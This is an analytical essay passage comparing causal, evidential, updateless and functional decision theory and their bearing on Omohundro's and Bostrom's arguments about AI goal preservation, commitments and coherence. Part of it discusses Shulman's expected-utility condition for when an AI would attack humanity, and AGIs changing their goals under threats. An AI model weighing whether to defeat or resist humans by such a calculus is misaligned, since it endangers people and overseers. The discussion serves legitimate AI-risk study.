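In his talk, Omohundro calls these exceptions "odd cases". In 2013, he still describes situations where systems want to change their goals as "rare and artificial", but he adds several that sound fairly ordinary. A system that has become very poor might accept payment to change its goals so that they promote a marketer's products. A defeated military system would rather accept changes that preserve some of its original goals than be completely destroyed. A "criminal" system might agree to add law-abiding terms to its utility function to avoid incarceration. In general, he says, a system can be induced to change its goals if it is convinced that the alternative is very likely to be worse for its current goals.

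These bargains seem to presuppose a system that would otherwise break its word once paid. The marketer wants advertising and presumably does not care about the system's motives, so she has no obvious reason to pay for a change of goals unless the system would otherwise take her money and stop advertising. Causal and evidential agents would both do this. An updateless system could keep its old goals and still keep its word, provided the marketer could recognize that it was updateless.

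An enforceable contract could also solve the marketer's problem, whatever decision theory the system followed. Omohundro's examples therefore make the most sense when outside enforcement is weak or expensive. They also considerably narrow his claim about goal preservation, because it then holds most securely for systems too strong to need anyone's money, trust or mercy.

### Promise-keeping as a final goal

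Bostrom lists four factors that might lead an agent to change its final goals. Two match Omohundro's first two exceptions, in which the agent may have preferences about its own goals, such as wanting to become compassionate, or may want to save storage. Bostrom adds a third, that others may have preferences about the agent's goals, and the agent might want to satisfy or frustrate those preferences. The fourth, social signaling, corresponds to the retribution exception.

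An agent may miss out on beneficial deals if potential partners cannot trust it to do its part. Bostrom suggests that it might therefore make honoring its earlier commitments a final goal, and let others verify that it has this goal. Agents that could change their goals flexibly and transparently could enforce deals among themselves this way.

Promise-keeping and retribution both require the agent to do something later that will by then only leave it worse off, and its partners or opponents know this. So Bostrom's exception is evidence of the same kind.

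The new goal reproduces only part of what an updateless agent would do. Suppose the driver in the desert says nothing about money and rescues only people who he predicts will pay him afterwards. An agent whose final goal is to honor its commitments hasn't committed to paying, so the driver predicts that it won't pay and leaves it behind. An updateless agent would pay even though it never promised to.

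In another footnote, Bostrom again assumes that commitments have to be binding. He lists reasons why a superintelligence without rivals might decline to develop a technology, including that it has made a binding strategic commitment, which continues to apply even if developing the technology would now be convenient. The word "binding" would be unnecessary for an agent that always kept to the policy it had chosen in advance.

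In his footnote on signaling, Bostrom refers readers to Shulman, who examined a related question about commitments by humans. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argues that the drives are less threatening when an AI could plausibly, but not confidently, defeat humanity. Such an AI is less likely to win a conflict, and it also has less motive to start one. Let p be the probability that it succeeds if it attacks, and let S, F and C be the utilities it assigns to success, failure and cooperation. Attacking is worthwhile only if

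p × S + (1 − p) × F > C.

Shulman suggests that humans could build systems whose demands take few resources to satisfy, and could credibly commit to narrowing the gap between C and S. The humans must prove that they will keep their word, so the AI does not have to change its goals. Causal and evidential AIs would usually agree about p. They might disagree if copies of the AI faced the same decision elsewhere, because an evidential AI would treat its own attack as evidence that the copies were attacking too.

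### Bostrom's footnote on evidential decision theory

In footnote 10, Bostrom says that an evidential decision theorist might take various actions, including changing its final goals, because of what the decision would indicate. For example, such an agent might believe that the universe contains other agents like it and that its own actions are some evidence of how they will act. It might then adopt an altruistic goal toward them, because this would be evidence that they had done the same.

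For example, suppose one agent wants as many paperclips as possible in the universe, and a similar agent in a distant galaxy wants as many staples as possible. They can never communicate, and each galaxy is richer in the material that the other agent needs. If the first agent decides to make some staples, it has evidence that the second is making some paperclips, and both can end up with more of what they want. A causal agent would make no staples, since nothing it does affects the other galaxy.

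Bostrom adds that an evidential agent might get an equivalent result without changing its final goals, by choosing at each moment to act as if it had the altruistic ones. This would not work for a promise, because the agent has to reassure someone who knows it will later be tempted to break its word. The paperclip agent is not tempted to stop making staples as long as each new batch is evidence of more paperclips elsewhere.

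The equivalence does not always hold. If an evidential agent found out exactly how many paperclips the other galaxy would ever contain, it would learn nothing more by making staples, so it would stop. An agent that had really acquired the altruistic goal would continue. Bostrom's suggestion therefore works for an agent that remains uncertain about the others, but not necessarily for one that learns what they have done.

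Evidential agents are not the only ones that might make staples. A functional agent could too if both agents ran the same decision procedure. Bostrom does not mention this possibility, and Yudkowsky and Soares did not publish *Functional Decision Theory* until five years later.

The footnote can be read in two ways. One is that the main text is about causal agents by default. Bostrom introduces the evidential consideration as "another type of factor" and leaves it out of his main list, as if an ordinary agent would ignore it. The signaling factor in that list also works through causal effects, since the agent changes its goals and others see the change and treat it better.

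Alternatively, Bostrom leaves the decision rule open and mentions it where he sees that it matters. Every reason in his main list would also motivate an evidential agent, because an action that causes others to trust the agent is evidence that they will trust it. On this reading, the main list gives reasons that causal and evidential agents share, and the footnote adds one that only evidential agents have.

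To decide between the two, we would need a claim in the main text that is true of causal agents and false of evidential ones, and none of the four factors provides one. The phrase "various actions" suggests that Bostrom knew the issue went beyond changing goals, but he does not return to it in his section on resource acquisition. He does not consider there that an evidential agent might leave part of its galaxy to others as evidence that similar agents elsewhere were doing the same. He seems to have left the decision rule open without working out everything that depends on it.

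Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gives some support to this reading. In it, he treats the choice of decision theory as a separate part of designing a superintelligence, alongside the choice of its goals and epistemology, and names causal, evidential and updateless decision theory among the candidates. So by 2014 he did not think that calling a machine an expected-utility maximizer settled which decision theory it followed. The book is only indirect evidence about the 2012 paper, and his list concerns what designers should choose, not what he assumed when he predicted how machines would behave.

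### Agents that others can read

Bostrom's warning about transparent agents, in his footnote 12 on the value of information, is another exception. In the variant of Newcomb's problem where the agent can look into the box, only the evidential agent lost money by learning something. But a causal agent can also end up worse off for knowing something if it is transparent.

Transparency is a problem for causal and evidential agents, which both choose act by act. If robbers can see that a guard knows the combination of a safe, for example, they have a reason to threaten her. A causal or evidential guard would open the safe to save herself, so she is safer if she never learns the combination. An updateless guard might adopt a policy of refusing to open it, whatever the threat. If the robbers could see this too, they would gain nothing by threatening her, and she could safely know the combination.

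Bostrom applies the same idea to cognitive enhancement. An agent may prefer less knowledge and intelligence if strategic commitments, signaling or other agents' preferences give it an incentive to do so. His exceptions to goal preservation and to cognitive enhancement therefore both arise because others can see something about the agent and respond to it.

His caveat about rivals is broader. For agents that compete with others of similar power, gathering more resources may not be worthwhile, and a latecomer may find that others have already claimed everything within reach. He adds that strategic considerations about possible rivals complicate the convergent reasons "in ways that we do not currently fully comprehend" and may importantly qualify his examples.

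This caveat covers many of the situations in which decision theories disagree, because rivals are the agents most likely to predict, inspect or bargain with a superintelligence. Bostrom's clearest examples involve what he calls a singleton, a superintelligence that faces no significant opposition, and for a singleton the decision rule would seldom matter. His argument is most secure in that case, and he admits that he does not know how much of it holds when others are powerful enough to respond.

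### When changing goals becomes normal

Miller and colleagues develop the retribution exception into a general argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI). They argue that an AGI should change its utility function if and only if it expects the change to make it better off, as judged by its current one. Usually, this condition will hold only if the AGI cares how other agents treat it and they can at least partly observe its utility function. An AGI that quickly became the most powerful agent in its environment would therefore probably keep its goals, whereas one with a few powerful neighbors would probably modify them.

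Miller and colleagues consider the objection that an AGI would contradict itself by changing its utility function to better satisfy its current one. Let U be the AGI's current utility function and π the best behavior according to U. Let U′ be a modified utility function and π′ the best behavior according to U′. If π′ does better than π by the standard of U, then π was not the best behavior according to U, so the AGI should adopt π′ and keep U. They answer that the best behavior may include changing U. For example, a villain with a brain scanner might threaten to destroy everything the AGI values unless it changes its utility function.

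This answer is correct for the villain, who cares about the utility function itself. It is less convincing for promises, where others mainly care about what the agent will do. In one example from Miller and colleagues, Alice can play Nice or Mean, and the AGI promises to reward her if she plays Nice. Giving the reward afterward would not benefit the AGI, so she does not believe the promise and plays Mean. Miller and colleagues propose that the AGI visibly give itself a strong dislike of breaking its word. But an updateless AGI could adopt a policy of rewarding Alice without changing its utility function, as long as she could verify how it makes decisions.

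A good reputation can make promises credible in repeated dealings, but Miller and colleagues argue that self-modification weakens this effect. An AGI that cheated one partner could later change its utility function so that new partners would trust it, so it has less to lose by cheating. They add that others who know an AGI could make itself honest will take its failure to do so as a sign of dishonesty.

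In another of their examples, even an updateless AGI would have to change its goals. A paperclip maximizer expects to meet hostile agents, so it visibly gives itself an intense dislike of green paperclips. Its enemies then make green paperclips to hurt it, which serves its original goal by increasing the total number of paperclips. They would not make them if they could see that it still valued every paperclip, however reliably it kept to its policies.

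A series of goal changes can also go badly wrong, even if each change is good by the standard the agent holds at the time. Suppose a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer form an alliance, and each gives half its weight to the other's goal. A more powerful AGI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its goals. They agree, because by their new standard the extra thumbtacks would outweigh the loss of every paperclip. After these two changes, the original paperclip maximizer is opposed to paperclips.

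Miller and colleagues suggest that when the paperclip maximizer made the first change, it should have made itself unwilling to accept any later change that was worse by its original standard. This is close to choosing a whole policy in advance. The drawback is that allies will trust an AGI less if its old goals still partly control its future ones.

Miller and colleagues mention the dispute between causal, evidential and functional decision theory but decline to go down that "rabbit hole". They acknowledge that it probably matters for a deeper analysis of some of their cases, such as blackmail. It may also matter for their most dramatic conclusion, which concerns AGIs that compete so fiercely that falling slightly behind means death. Each day, every AGI meets another in a game that resembles the prisoner's dilemma. The paper stipulates that the players can reliably cooperate only by using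 their utility functions to signal that they will cooperate if the other player sends the same signal. Let p now be the share of its utility function that an AGI devotes to influencing others. If a higher p brings more resources, and many AGIs are struggling to survive, competition pushes p toward 1. The AGIs then give up almost everything they originally valued and may end up with nearly identical utility functions.

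Causal AGIs might well need such signals. But AGIs that use the same technology and have nearly the same goals probably reason in much the same way, which makes them similar to the psychological twins. Evidential or functional AGIs in that position might cooperate without any signal, and competition would then give them less reason to abandon their original goals.

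## What the cited theorems settle and what they do not

Omohundro and Yudkowsky both claim mathematical support for their picture of a rational agent. Omohundro cites the expected utility theorem, which goes back to von Neumann. In his coherence essay on Arbital, Yudkowsky points to a large family of theorems and calls one by the statistician Abraham Wald the real argument for expected utility. Bostrom relies less on such results. He doubts that Dutch books (sets of bets that together guarantee a loss) give agents a general reason to become coherent.

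None of the cited theorems proves that a rational agent must use a particular action counterfactual, because each starts from a description of the agent's options that already links acts to outcomes. Such a proof would largely settle what "expected utility" means in the texts that cite the theorem.

### Where the link comes in

Von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), start with an agent who ranks lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Suppose the agent can compare any two lotteries, her rankings never go in circles, she regards no outcome as infinitely better than another, and she satisfies a condition called Independence. As Gustafsson states it in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, Independence requires that if she prefers X to Y, she also prefers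 a lottery between X and Z to a lottery between Y and Z that gives Z the same probability. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that some utility function then fits her rankings, so that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

Their theorem covers preferences among lotteries, not acts. To apply it to Newcomb's problem, we must first decide which lottery an agent gets by taking both boxes. For an evidential agent, it is a 99% chance of $1,000 and a 1% chance of $1,001,000. For a causal agent who thinks the million is there with probability p, it is a chance p of $1,001,000 and a chance 1 − p of $1,000. Both agents can meet all the theorem's conditions and rank lotteries the same way while disagreeing about which lottery they are getting.

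Von Neumann and Morgenstern also take the probabilities as given, whereas Omohundro's agent has subjective probabilities of its own. Leonard Savage supplied a theorem for that kind of agent in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Savage distinguishes states of the world from outcomes, and treats an act as a function that assigns an outcome to every state. From conditions on the agent's preferences among acts, he derives both her probabilities and her utilities, and the expected utility of an act a becomes

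EU(a) = Σ P(s) × U(a(s)),

where the sum runs over the states s. The act appears in the utility term but not in P(s). Savage's agent has one set of probabilities for the states and uses it for every act, so the formula makes sense only if the states are independent of what she does. The theorem leaves it to the user to find such states and to decide what kind of independence they need.

### Newcomb's problem described twice

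If the states are "box B is full" and "box B is empty", taking both boxes pays $1,000 more in either state. It therefore has the higher expected utility under Savage's formula, whatever probability the agent gives to a full box.

We can describe the same choice with the states "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong":

| | Prediction is right | Prediction is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes box B only | 1,000,000 | 0 |
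| Agent takes both boxes | 1,000 | 1,001,000 |

With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, taking one box is now worth 990,000 and taking both is worth 11,000, the same values as for an evidential agent. Under the formula, taking one box is therefore the better choice, as it is whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

The advice reverses, even though the boxes, the money and the predictor are the same, because each pair of states is independent of the agent's choice in a different sense. The contents of the box are causally independent of her choice but not probabilistically independent of it, because a full box is far more likely given that she takes only that box. The accuracy of the prediction is probabilistically independent of her choice, since the prediction is 99% likely to be right either way. It is not causally independent, because once the prediction has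 been made, her choice determines whether it is right. A causal theorist will therefore insist on the states "full" and "empty", and an evidential theorist on "right" and "wrong".

A functional agent needs states that do not depend on her decision procedure. In Newcomb's problem she can use "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong", as the evidential agent does. For the termite letter she would use "termites" and "no termites". An evidential agent who has read the letter cannot use those states, because for that agent paying is evidence that there are no termites. Savage's theorem can therefore apply to all three kinds of agent, once someone has chosen the states.

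### Wald's theorem and the inspector

Wald's complete class theorem is about rules for acting on observations. For example, an inspector might test a few lamps from a shipment and then accept or reject the whole shipment. Her rule r assigns a decision r(x) to every possible test result x. The state s is the true quality of the shipment, and L(s, r(x)) is her loss from that decision in state s. One rule dominates another if its expected loss is no greater in any state and is smaller in at least one. Wald proved that, under certain mathematical conditions, every undominated rule either minimizes the average loss for some prior probabilities over the states or is a limit of rules that do.

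That average loss is

Σ P(s) × P(x | s) × L(s, r(x)),

where the sum runs over all states and test results. Neither probability depends on r, because the quality of the lamps and the results of the tests have nothing to do with how the inspector will respond to them. The sum therefore splits into separate parts, one for each test result, and each part depends on r only through the decision for that result. The inspector can choose her whole rule in advance, or she can wait for the result, update by Bayes' rule and then decide. She ends up doing the same thing.

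So although Wald's inspector chooses a policy, the theorem gives no reason to prefer updateless choice to choosing afresh. The two kinds of choice differ in Parfit's desert, where the probability that the agent ever sees the city depends on what her rule prescribes there. To describe that case, we would have to replace P(x | s) with P(x | s, r). The sum would then no longer split, and Wald's theorem would not apply.

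Whether one rule dominates another also depends on the choice of states. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes dominates taking one if the state is the content of box B, but not if the state is the accuracy of the prediction. Yudkowsky thinks a rational agent takes one box, so he would have to reject the content of box B as the state before he could apply Wald's theorem to the problem.

### A theorem for each theory

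Richard Jeffrey's evidential theory has a representation theorem of its own, which the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved in the 1960s. In Jeffrey's framework an agent ranks propositions, such as "I take one box" or "box B is full", and acts are simply propositions that she can make true. The central condition is that if A and B cannot both be true, then "A or B" ranks no higher than the better of them and no lower than the worse. With some further conditions, it follows that the agent has probabilities P and values V for which

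V(A or B) = [P(A) × V(A) + P(B) × V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

The value of an act is then the average value of the ways it might turn out, weighted by their probabilities given the act. The result is the same however we divide up the possibilities, so nobody has to choose special states. Taking one box has a value of 990,000 whether we distinguish full boxes from empty ones or right predictions from wrong ones. Unlike in Savage's theorem, however, the agent's preferences generally do not determine a single probability function.

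Causal decision theory also has a representation theorem. In *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), James Joyce proved one for a general theory in which an agent evaluates each act on the supposition that she performs it. This general theory becomes Jeffrey's theory if she supposes an act by conditioning on it as a piece of news, and causal decision theory if she supposes it causally. *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* reviews six versions of the causal theory, including Joyce's, and finds that all but Brian Skyrms's are explicitly counterfactual. Skyrms accepts a counterfactual reformulation of his version.

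Yudkowsky and Soares offer no comparable theorem for functional decision theory. That leaves their theory less developed, but it does not make either evidential or causal decision theory more rational than the other. Anyone who cites a theorem to argue that a rational agent must maximize expected utility still has to say which theorem.

The simpler arguments in the coherence essay are just as neutral. In one of them, someone gives a coin a 60% probability of heads and a 70% probability of tails. Yudkowsky offers her 0.8 apples if it lands heads and 0.8 apples if it lands tails, in exchange for one apple. She values the offer at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, so she accepts it and is certain to lose 0.2 apples. The probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes should therefore not add up to more than 1. Evidential, causal and functional agents all respect this limit, because each of them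 assigns the possible outcomes of every act probabilities that add up to 1.

### Two pennies and a switch

The essay's argument for Independence is more selective. Yudkowsky says he doesn't know a simple way to demonstrate Wald's theorem, so he illustrates part of the idea with a puzzle adapted from the economist Maurice Allais.

Most people offered a choice between $1,000,000 for certain and a 90% chance of $5,000,000 take the certain $1,000,000. When other people choose between a 50% chance of $1,000,000 and a 45% chance of $5,000,000, most go for the larger prize. But the second choice is the same as the first, with a coin toss beforehand that cancels the game half the time. No utility function fits both preferences. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, and u and v are the utilities of the smaller and larger prizes, then preferring the certain $1,000,000 means that u > 0.9v. Preferring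 the 45% chance of $5,000,000 means that 0.5u < 0.45v, so u < 0.9v.

Yudkowsky shows how this inconsistency can lose an agent money. A switch can point to A, a certain million, or B, a 90% chance of five million, and it starts at A. He will toss a coin, pay nothing if it lands heads, and play whichever option the switch points to if it lands tails. Before the toss, an agent with the usual preferences pays a penny to move the switch to B. If the coin lands tails, she now prefers the certain million and pays another penny to move the switch back, so she has spent two cents to end up where she began. If it lands heads, she has spent one cent for nothing.

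The second payment depends on how she responds to the coin. Yudkowsky describes her as "having observed the coin and updated on its state", and then lets her make a new choice. Causal and evidential agents both choose this way. They would also agree about every probability in the example, as they do in the fruit trades. So both would lose the two cents if they had these preferences.

An updateless agent with exactly the same preferences compares whole plans before the toss:

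| Plan | If heads | If tails |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch at A | nothing | $1,000,000 |
| Move it to B and leave it there | lose 1 cent | 90% chance of $5,000,000, minus 1 cent |
| Move it to B, then back to A | lose 1 cent | $1,000,000, minus 2 cents |

She prefers a 45% chance of $5,000,000 to a 50% chance of $1,000,000, so she moves the switch to B. When the coin lands tails, she keeps to her plan and turns down the offer to move it back. She has paid one cent for something she wanted, and no other plan would have left her better off in every outcome. Yet she violates Independence, and no utility function fits her preferences.

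### Is it rational to keep to the plan?

*On The Independence Axiom*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in March 2026, makes this reply at length. It starts from a 1988 result by the economist Peter Hammond, who showed that an agent must satisfy Independence if she meets two conditions. One is dynamic consistency, which means that she carries out the plans she makes. The other is consequentialism, which here means that her choice at any point depends only on what can still happen. Dynamic consistency alone protects her from being led in a circle, so she can give up consequentialism, violate Independence and still be safe. In 1990 the philosopher Edward McClennen defended this way of choosing, which he called resolute choice.

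Foresight can also prevent the two-cent loss, because an agent who knows she will want the switch back at A after tails has no reason to move it to B. But the philosopher Elliott Thornley pointed out in a comment on the essay that such agents sometimes pay to keep things they could have kept for free. Suppose the switch starts at B. Before the toss, the farsighted agent wants it to stay there, but she knows that after tails she would pay to move it. She might therefore buy a lock for a dollar, whereas a resolute agent would leave the switch at B without one.

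Thornley also raised an objection to resolute choice that he credits to Gustafsson. If the resolute agent still prefers the certain million after the coin has landed tails, she acts against her own preferences when she chooses. If she no longer prefers it, her preferences have changed, and her success does nothing to vindicate the ones she started with. The essay's author answers that an agent's preferences can be about whole courses of events from the beginning, in which case they never change and she never acts against them.

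That answer is consistent, but it means that after tails the agent must still rank the 90% chance above the certain million because the coin could have landed heads. Many people would find that strange, though an updateless agent reasons this way all the time, for example when she pays the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker.

In a 2022 comment that the essay quotes, Scott Garrabrant, a researcher on the foundations of decision theory, concluded from this that expected utility maximization is a mistake. As far as he knew, every argument for utility assumes that an agent who makes an observation stops caring about the possible worlds in which it went differently, but updateless agents continue to care about those worlds. He added that the discovery of updateless choice should have made the mistake obvious.

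His conclusion goes further than the example of the switch, which shows that an updateless agent can violate Independence without being led in a circle, but not that she should. She could just as well choose the policy with the highest expected utility. As one commenter on the essay observed, agents who obey Independence can also be described as sticking to their original plans. Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory in 2009, says it grew partly out of his doubts about Independence. His first version still maximized expected utility when dealing with uncertainty about mathematics, but he called this a temporary placeholder.

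In 2012, Benja Fallenstein gave an argument for Independence that does not rely on choosing afresh. Fallenstein imagines a perfect reasoner that selects among complete plans, each specifying what to do in every possible situation. The argument's premise is that if one result of an experiment would make a plan look better than it does now, and the other would make it look no worse, the plan should already look better. In the case of the switch, tails makes A look better and heads makes no difference, so an agent should prefer A before the toss. The argument applies to an updateless agent, who also chooses among complete plans. But she can reject the premise, because she does not accept that her ranking of plans should follow how attractive they would look after each result.

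One can also deny that the usual preferences violate Independence. Thornley suggests that winning nothing is worse after giving up a certain million, because of the disappointment. The two games then have different outcomes, and an ordinary utility function can fit both choices. The 2026 essay objects that if we may redescribe outcomes like this, no behavior could count as a violation. Yudkowsky accepts that people may value the feeling of certainty, but says such values do not fit into the formalism. He also doubts that a minute of comfort is worth giving up a good chance of another $4,000,000.

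This shows that Yudkowsky's example assumes an agent who chooses afresh after each observation, which is not the kind of agent he considers ideal, but it does not help decide between the causal and evidential readings of the coherence essay. Thornley goes further in *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023) and argues that no theorem shows that agents must act like expected-utility maximizers or else pursue dominated strategies. According to him, an agent who cannot compare some of her options can avoid such strategies by never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down.

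### Taking money from causal agents

If losing money for nothing is a sign of irrationality, we can test decision theories by looking for cases in which they recommend it. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes such a case for causal decision theory. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may buy one of them or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what the buyer would do and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy. Her predictions are 75% accurate, and the buyer knows all this.

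Any box he buys has a 25% chance of containing money, so buying is worth 0.25 × 3 − 1 = −$0.25 on average. Evidential and functional agents therefore keep their dollar. A causal agent reasons from the probabilities he has before he chooses. Let p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities that the seller expected him to buy box 1 or box 2, and p₀ his probability that she expected him to buy neither. Box 1 contains money with probability p₀ + p₂, and box 2 with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one box has at least a 50% chance of containing $3. He expects to gain at least 0.5 × 3 − 1 = $0.50 from that box, so he buys it. Once he has paid, he believes, as the seller does, that the box is probably empty.

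This is only an expected loss, and causal and evidential theorists disagree about how to calculate expectations. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore add a step that makes the loss certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer cannot bind himself on Monday to refuse the boxes on Tuesday. If he is a causal agent, he knows that he will buy a box, and on Monday he expects to lose $0.25 on it, as any outside observer would. He therefore pays the $0.20 to cancel the sale. He could have lost nothing by refusing both offers.

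The seller can profit with very little predictive skill, even if causal theorists are right that nobody can predict a rational agent so well. If she is right 51% of the time, she can put $2.02 in the boxes instead of $3. The buyer then sees an even chance of $2.02 for a dollar, while the seller makes about a cent per sale on average. The buyer could make himself unpredictable by tossing a coin, but orthodox causal decision theory never requires him to, and the seller could leave the boxes empty if she sees him do it. Oesterheld and Conitzer also consider a buyer that is a deterministic program whose source code the seller knows, so she can predict it perfectly. They find it unsatisfactory to conclude that such a program cannot follow causal decision theory.

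Another defense is that an agent's perspective may legitimately change over time. In Newcomb's problem, a causal agent would pay to commit himself to one box before the predictor studies him, but would take both boxes afterwards because he can no longer influence the prediction. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that no such event occurs between Monday and Tuesday, since the seller made her prediction on Sunday. The buyer's evaluation changes only because he treats his present choice differently from his future ones.

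The philosopher Arif Ahmed makes a similar point in his book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. According to *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, Wolfgang Schwarz's discussion of the book, the simplest argument for taking both boxes relies on the principle that people should not choose an act if they know that a particular alternative would leave them better off. Ahmed argues that whatever supports this principle also supports applying it to sequences of acts. The buyer who pays on Monday violates the principle for sequences, because he knows that refusing both offers would leave him $0.20 richer.

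Schwarz defends a version of causal decision theory against another of Ahmed's cases. An agent can press a button, which costs her $1 if a reliable predictor expected her to press it and earns her $1 if he did not. Afterwards she can bet that the prediction was accurate, which wins $0.50 if it was and loses $1.50 if it wasn't. If she takes the bet, her total in dollars is as follows:

| | Predictor expected her to press | Predictor expected her not to press |
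|---|---|---|
| She presses | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| She does not press | −1.50 | 0.50 |

Ahmed argues that if an agent who follows causal decision theory thinks the predictor probably expected her to press, she will press, take the bet and lose $0.50 for certain. Schwarz, in *A dutch book against CDT?*, replies that her probabilities should change while she deliberates. As she becomes inclined not to press, she becomes more confident that the predictor foresaw this, which makes not pressing look better still. She should settle on the best decision that remains attractive once she expects to make it, which here is not pressing. That will probably earn her $0.50. Schwarz concedes that agents who follow versions of causal decision theory that allow any stable decision may not avoid the loss so easily.

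Schwarz's *More troublesome sequential choices* also discusses the two-box case, which is harder to handle this way. A buyer who expects to choose box 1 will think the money is probably in box 2, and vice versa. If he expects to buy neither, both boxes look worth buying. The only stable state is to be evenly undecided between the boxes, and this still loses $0.25 on average if the seller can foresee which box he will take.

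Causal theorists could modify their theory instead. If the buyer chose a whole policy on Monday and kept to it on Tuesday, he would avoid the certain loss by not paying the $0.20, because a policy of refusing both offers is certain to leave him better off. But in both versions of the case, the seller has already made her prediction when he chooses, so buying a box still looks profitable to him, and he still loses $0.25 on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer think a cautious buyer might do better if he considered several sets of probabilities and judged each option by the set that is worst for it. Both boxes would then look bad, so he would keep his dollar. He could still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because that pays $1,000 more whatever the probabilities are.

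Evidential agents are also vulnerable to arguments of this kind. In the version of Newcomb's problem where the agent can look into box B, an evidential agent would pay to be prevented from looking. Conitzer himself published a Dutch book in 2015 against evidential agents who are unsure what day it is. Oesterheld and Conitzer nonetheless call their case devastating for orthodox causal decision theory, and they remark that it would be odd to accept Dutch book arguments for expected utility but not for anything further. This is a fair challenge to anyone who accepts the coherence essay and thinks of the ideal agent as causal. Their argument tells us little about what Omohundro and Yudkowsky had in mind, because it appeared after both had written their texts.

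### Demski's bet

Abram Demski has tried to turn the coherence argument into a general constraint on action counterfactuals. He first presented the argument in *Dutch-Booking CDT* and published a revised version in October 2020. He claims that a bookmaker can exploit any agent whose counterfactual expectation for an act differs from her conditional expectation, provided that she gives the act nonzero probability.

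A causal agent in Newcomb's problem thinks there is a 1% chance that she will take only box B. Her probability that box B contains the million is 0.01 × 0.99 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0198, so her counterfactual expectation for taking one box is $19,800. Her conditional expectation is $990,000. Shortly before she chooses, a bookmaker offers her a contract that applies only if she takes one box, and pays her whatever she gets from the box minus $19,800. She uses her ordinary probabilities when she bets in advance, so she values the contract at 0.01 × (990,000 − 19,800) = $9,702 and buys it for $200.

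When she is about to choose, the bookmaker offers to buy the contract back for $100. She now evaluates her options causally. If she took one box, she would expect $19,800 from it, so the contract would be worth nothing on average. If she takes both boxes, the contract is void. Either way, she is happy to sell it for $100. She has lost $100 for certain, and the bookmaker didn't need to know anything she didn't.

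She can avoid the loss if she is certain that she will take both boxes, since the contract is then worthless to her from the start. An agent who settled both trades as a single plan would also avoid it, because she would notice that together they cost $100 and refuse them. A causal theorist can also say that some differences between the two expectations are legitimate. The agent who can pick up $1 or $100 might take the $1 only during a dizzy spell that does her $1,000 worth of harm. Conditional on taking the $1, she expects to be badly off, but she is right to believe that taking it deliberately would do her no harm. The bookmaker cannot be sure of a profit, because the agent will be in no state to sell the contract back during a dizzy spell. Demski's argument therefore works best for an agent who might deliberately choose any of her options.

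In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski applies his conclusion to every kind of counterfactual, including the logical ones that functional decision theory requires. Evidential decision theory meets his constraint automatically, but he does not endorse it because of a problem called Troll Bridge. In this problem, an agent gains 10 if it crosses a bridge safely and 0 if it stays put. If the agent crosses only because its own logic is inconsistent, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent loses 10.

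Suppose the agent evaluates acts by what it can prove about them, and that it could prove that crossing leads to an explosion. It would then cross only if its logic was inconsistent, in which case the troll would blow up the bridge. This reasoning lets the agent prove that if it could prove that crossing leads to an explosion, then crossing would lead to an explosion. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, the agent can then prove that crossing leads to an explosion. It therefore never crosses, although it could have done so safely.

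Demski proposes keeping counterfactual and conditional expectations separate but making them agree in the situations an agent actually faces. The agent could then expect 10 from crossing and go ahead, because a hypothetical proof that crossing is bad would not change what it expects from crossing. He admits that he has not yet constructed a theory that does this, and says that such a theory would not handle problems that require updateless choice.

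## What the authors and their colleagues wrote about decision theory

In 2017, Yudkowsky published an essay arguing that coherent agents maximize expected utility. The same year, he and Soares published a paper arguing that both standard ways of calculating expected utility are mistaken. Yudkowsky treated the case for expected utility and the choice between decision theories as separate questions, so the two positions need not conflict. Of the three authors, only he is known as an advocate of functional decision theory, which is a reason not to treat the classic texts on AI risk as the work of one community that had already turned against causal decision theory.

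### Who held which theory, and when

| Year | Texts on advanced AI | Decision theory |
|---|---|---|
| 2007–2008 | Omohundro on self-improvement and AI drives | |
| 2009 | | Updateless decision theory |
| 2010 | | Timeless decision theory |
| 2012 | Bostrom on instrumental convergence | |
| 2017 | Yudkowsky on coherent decisions | Functional decision theory |

Omohundro wrote in 2008, before the newer decision theories had their present names. Some of their ideas already existed, and Yudkowsky and Soares count the philosopher David Gauthier's work from 1994 and Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006) among the forerunners of their own theory. But the established theories at the time were causal and evidential decision theory.

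Wei Dai described updateless decision theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, posted on LessWrong in August 2009, partly because Yudkowsky seemed unlikely to publish his own theory soon. Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, with access to the AI's source code and everything it remembers and senses, and to work out how to choose its output. His first version ranked single actions, and he changed it to rank whole policies in February 2010, according to the *Timeline of decision theory*, a chronology that Issa Rice began.

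Yudkowsky's paper on timeless decision theory also came out in 2010. The theory uses a causal model much as causal decision theory does, but the agent imagines changing its algorithm's output instead of its physical act. Functional decision theory grew out of this idea and Dai's.

Bostrom could have drawn on all of this in 2012, but there is little sign that he took a side. He endorses no theory in his footnote on evidential agents or in his 2014 list of candidate theories for a superintelligence. The *Timeline* has no entry for him or for Omohundro, though its focus is narrow and it lists many known gaps. A technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, presents its *Anthropic Decision Theory* as a special case of updateless and functional decision theory. People around him evidently took these theories seriously, but we can't infer his own view from that.

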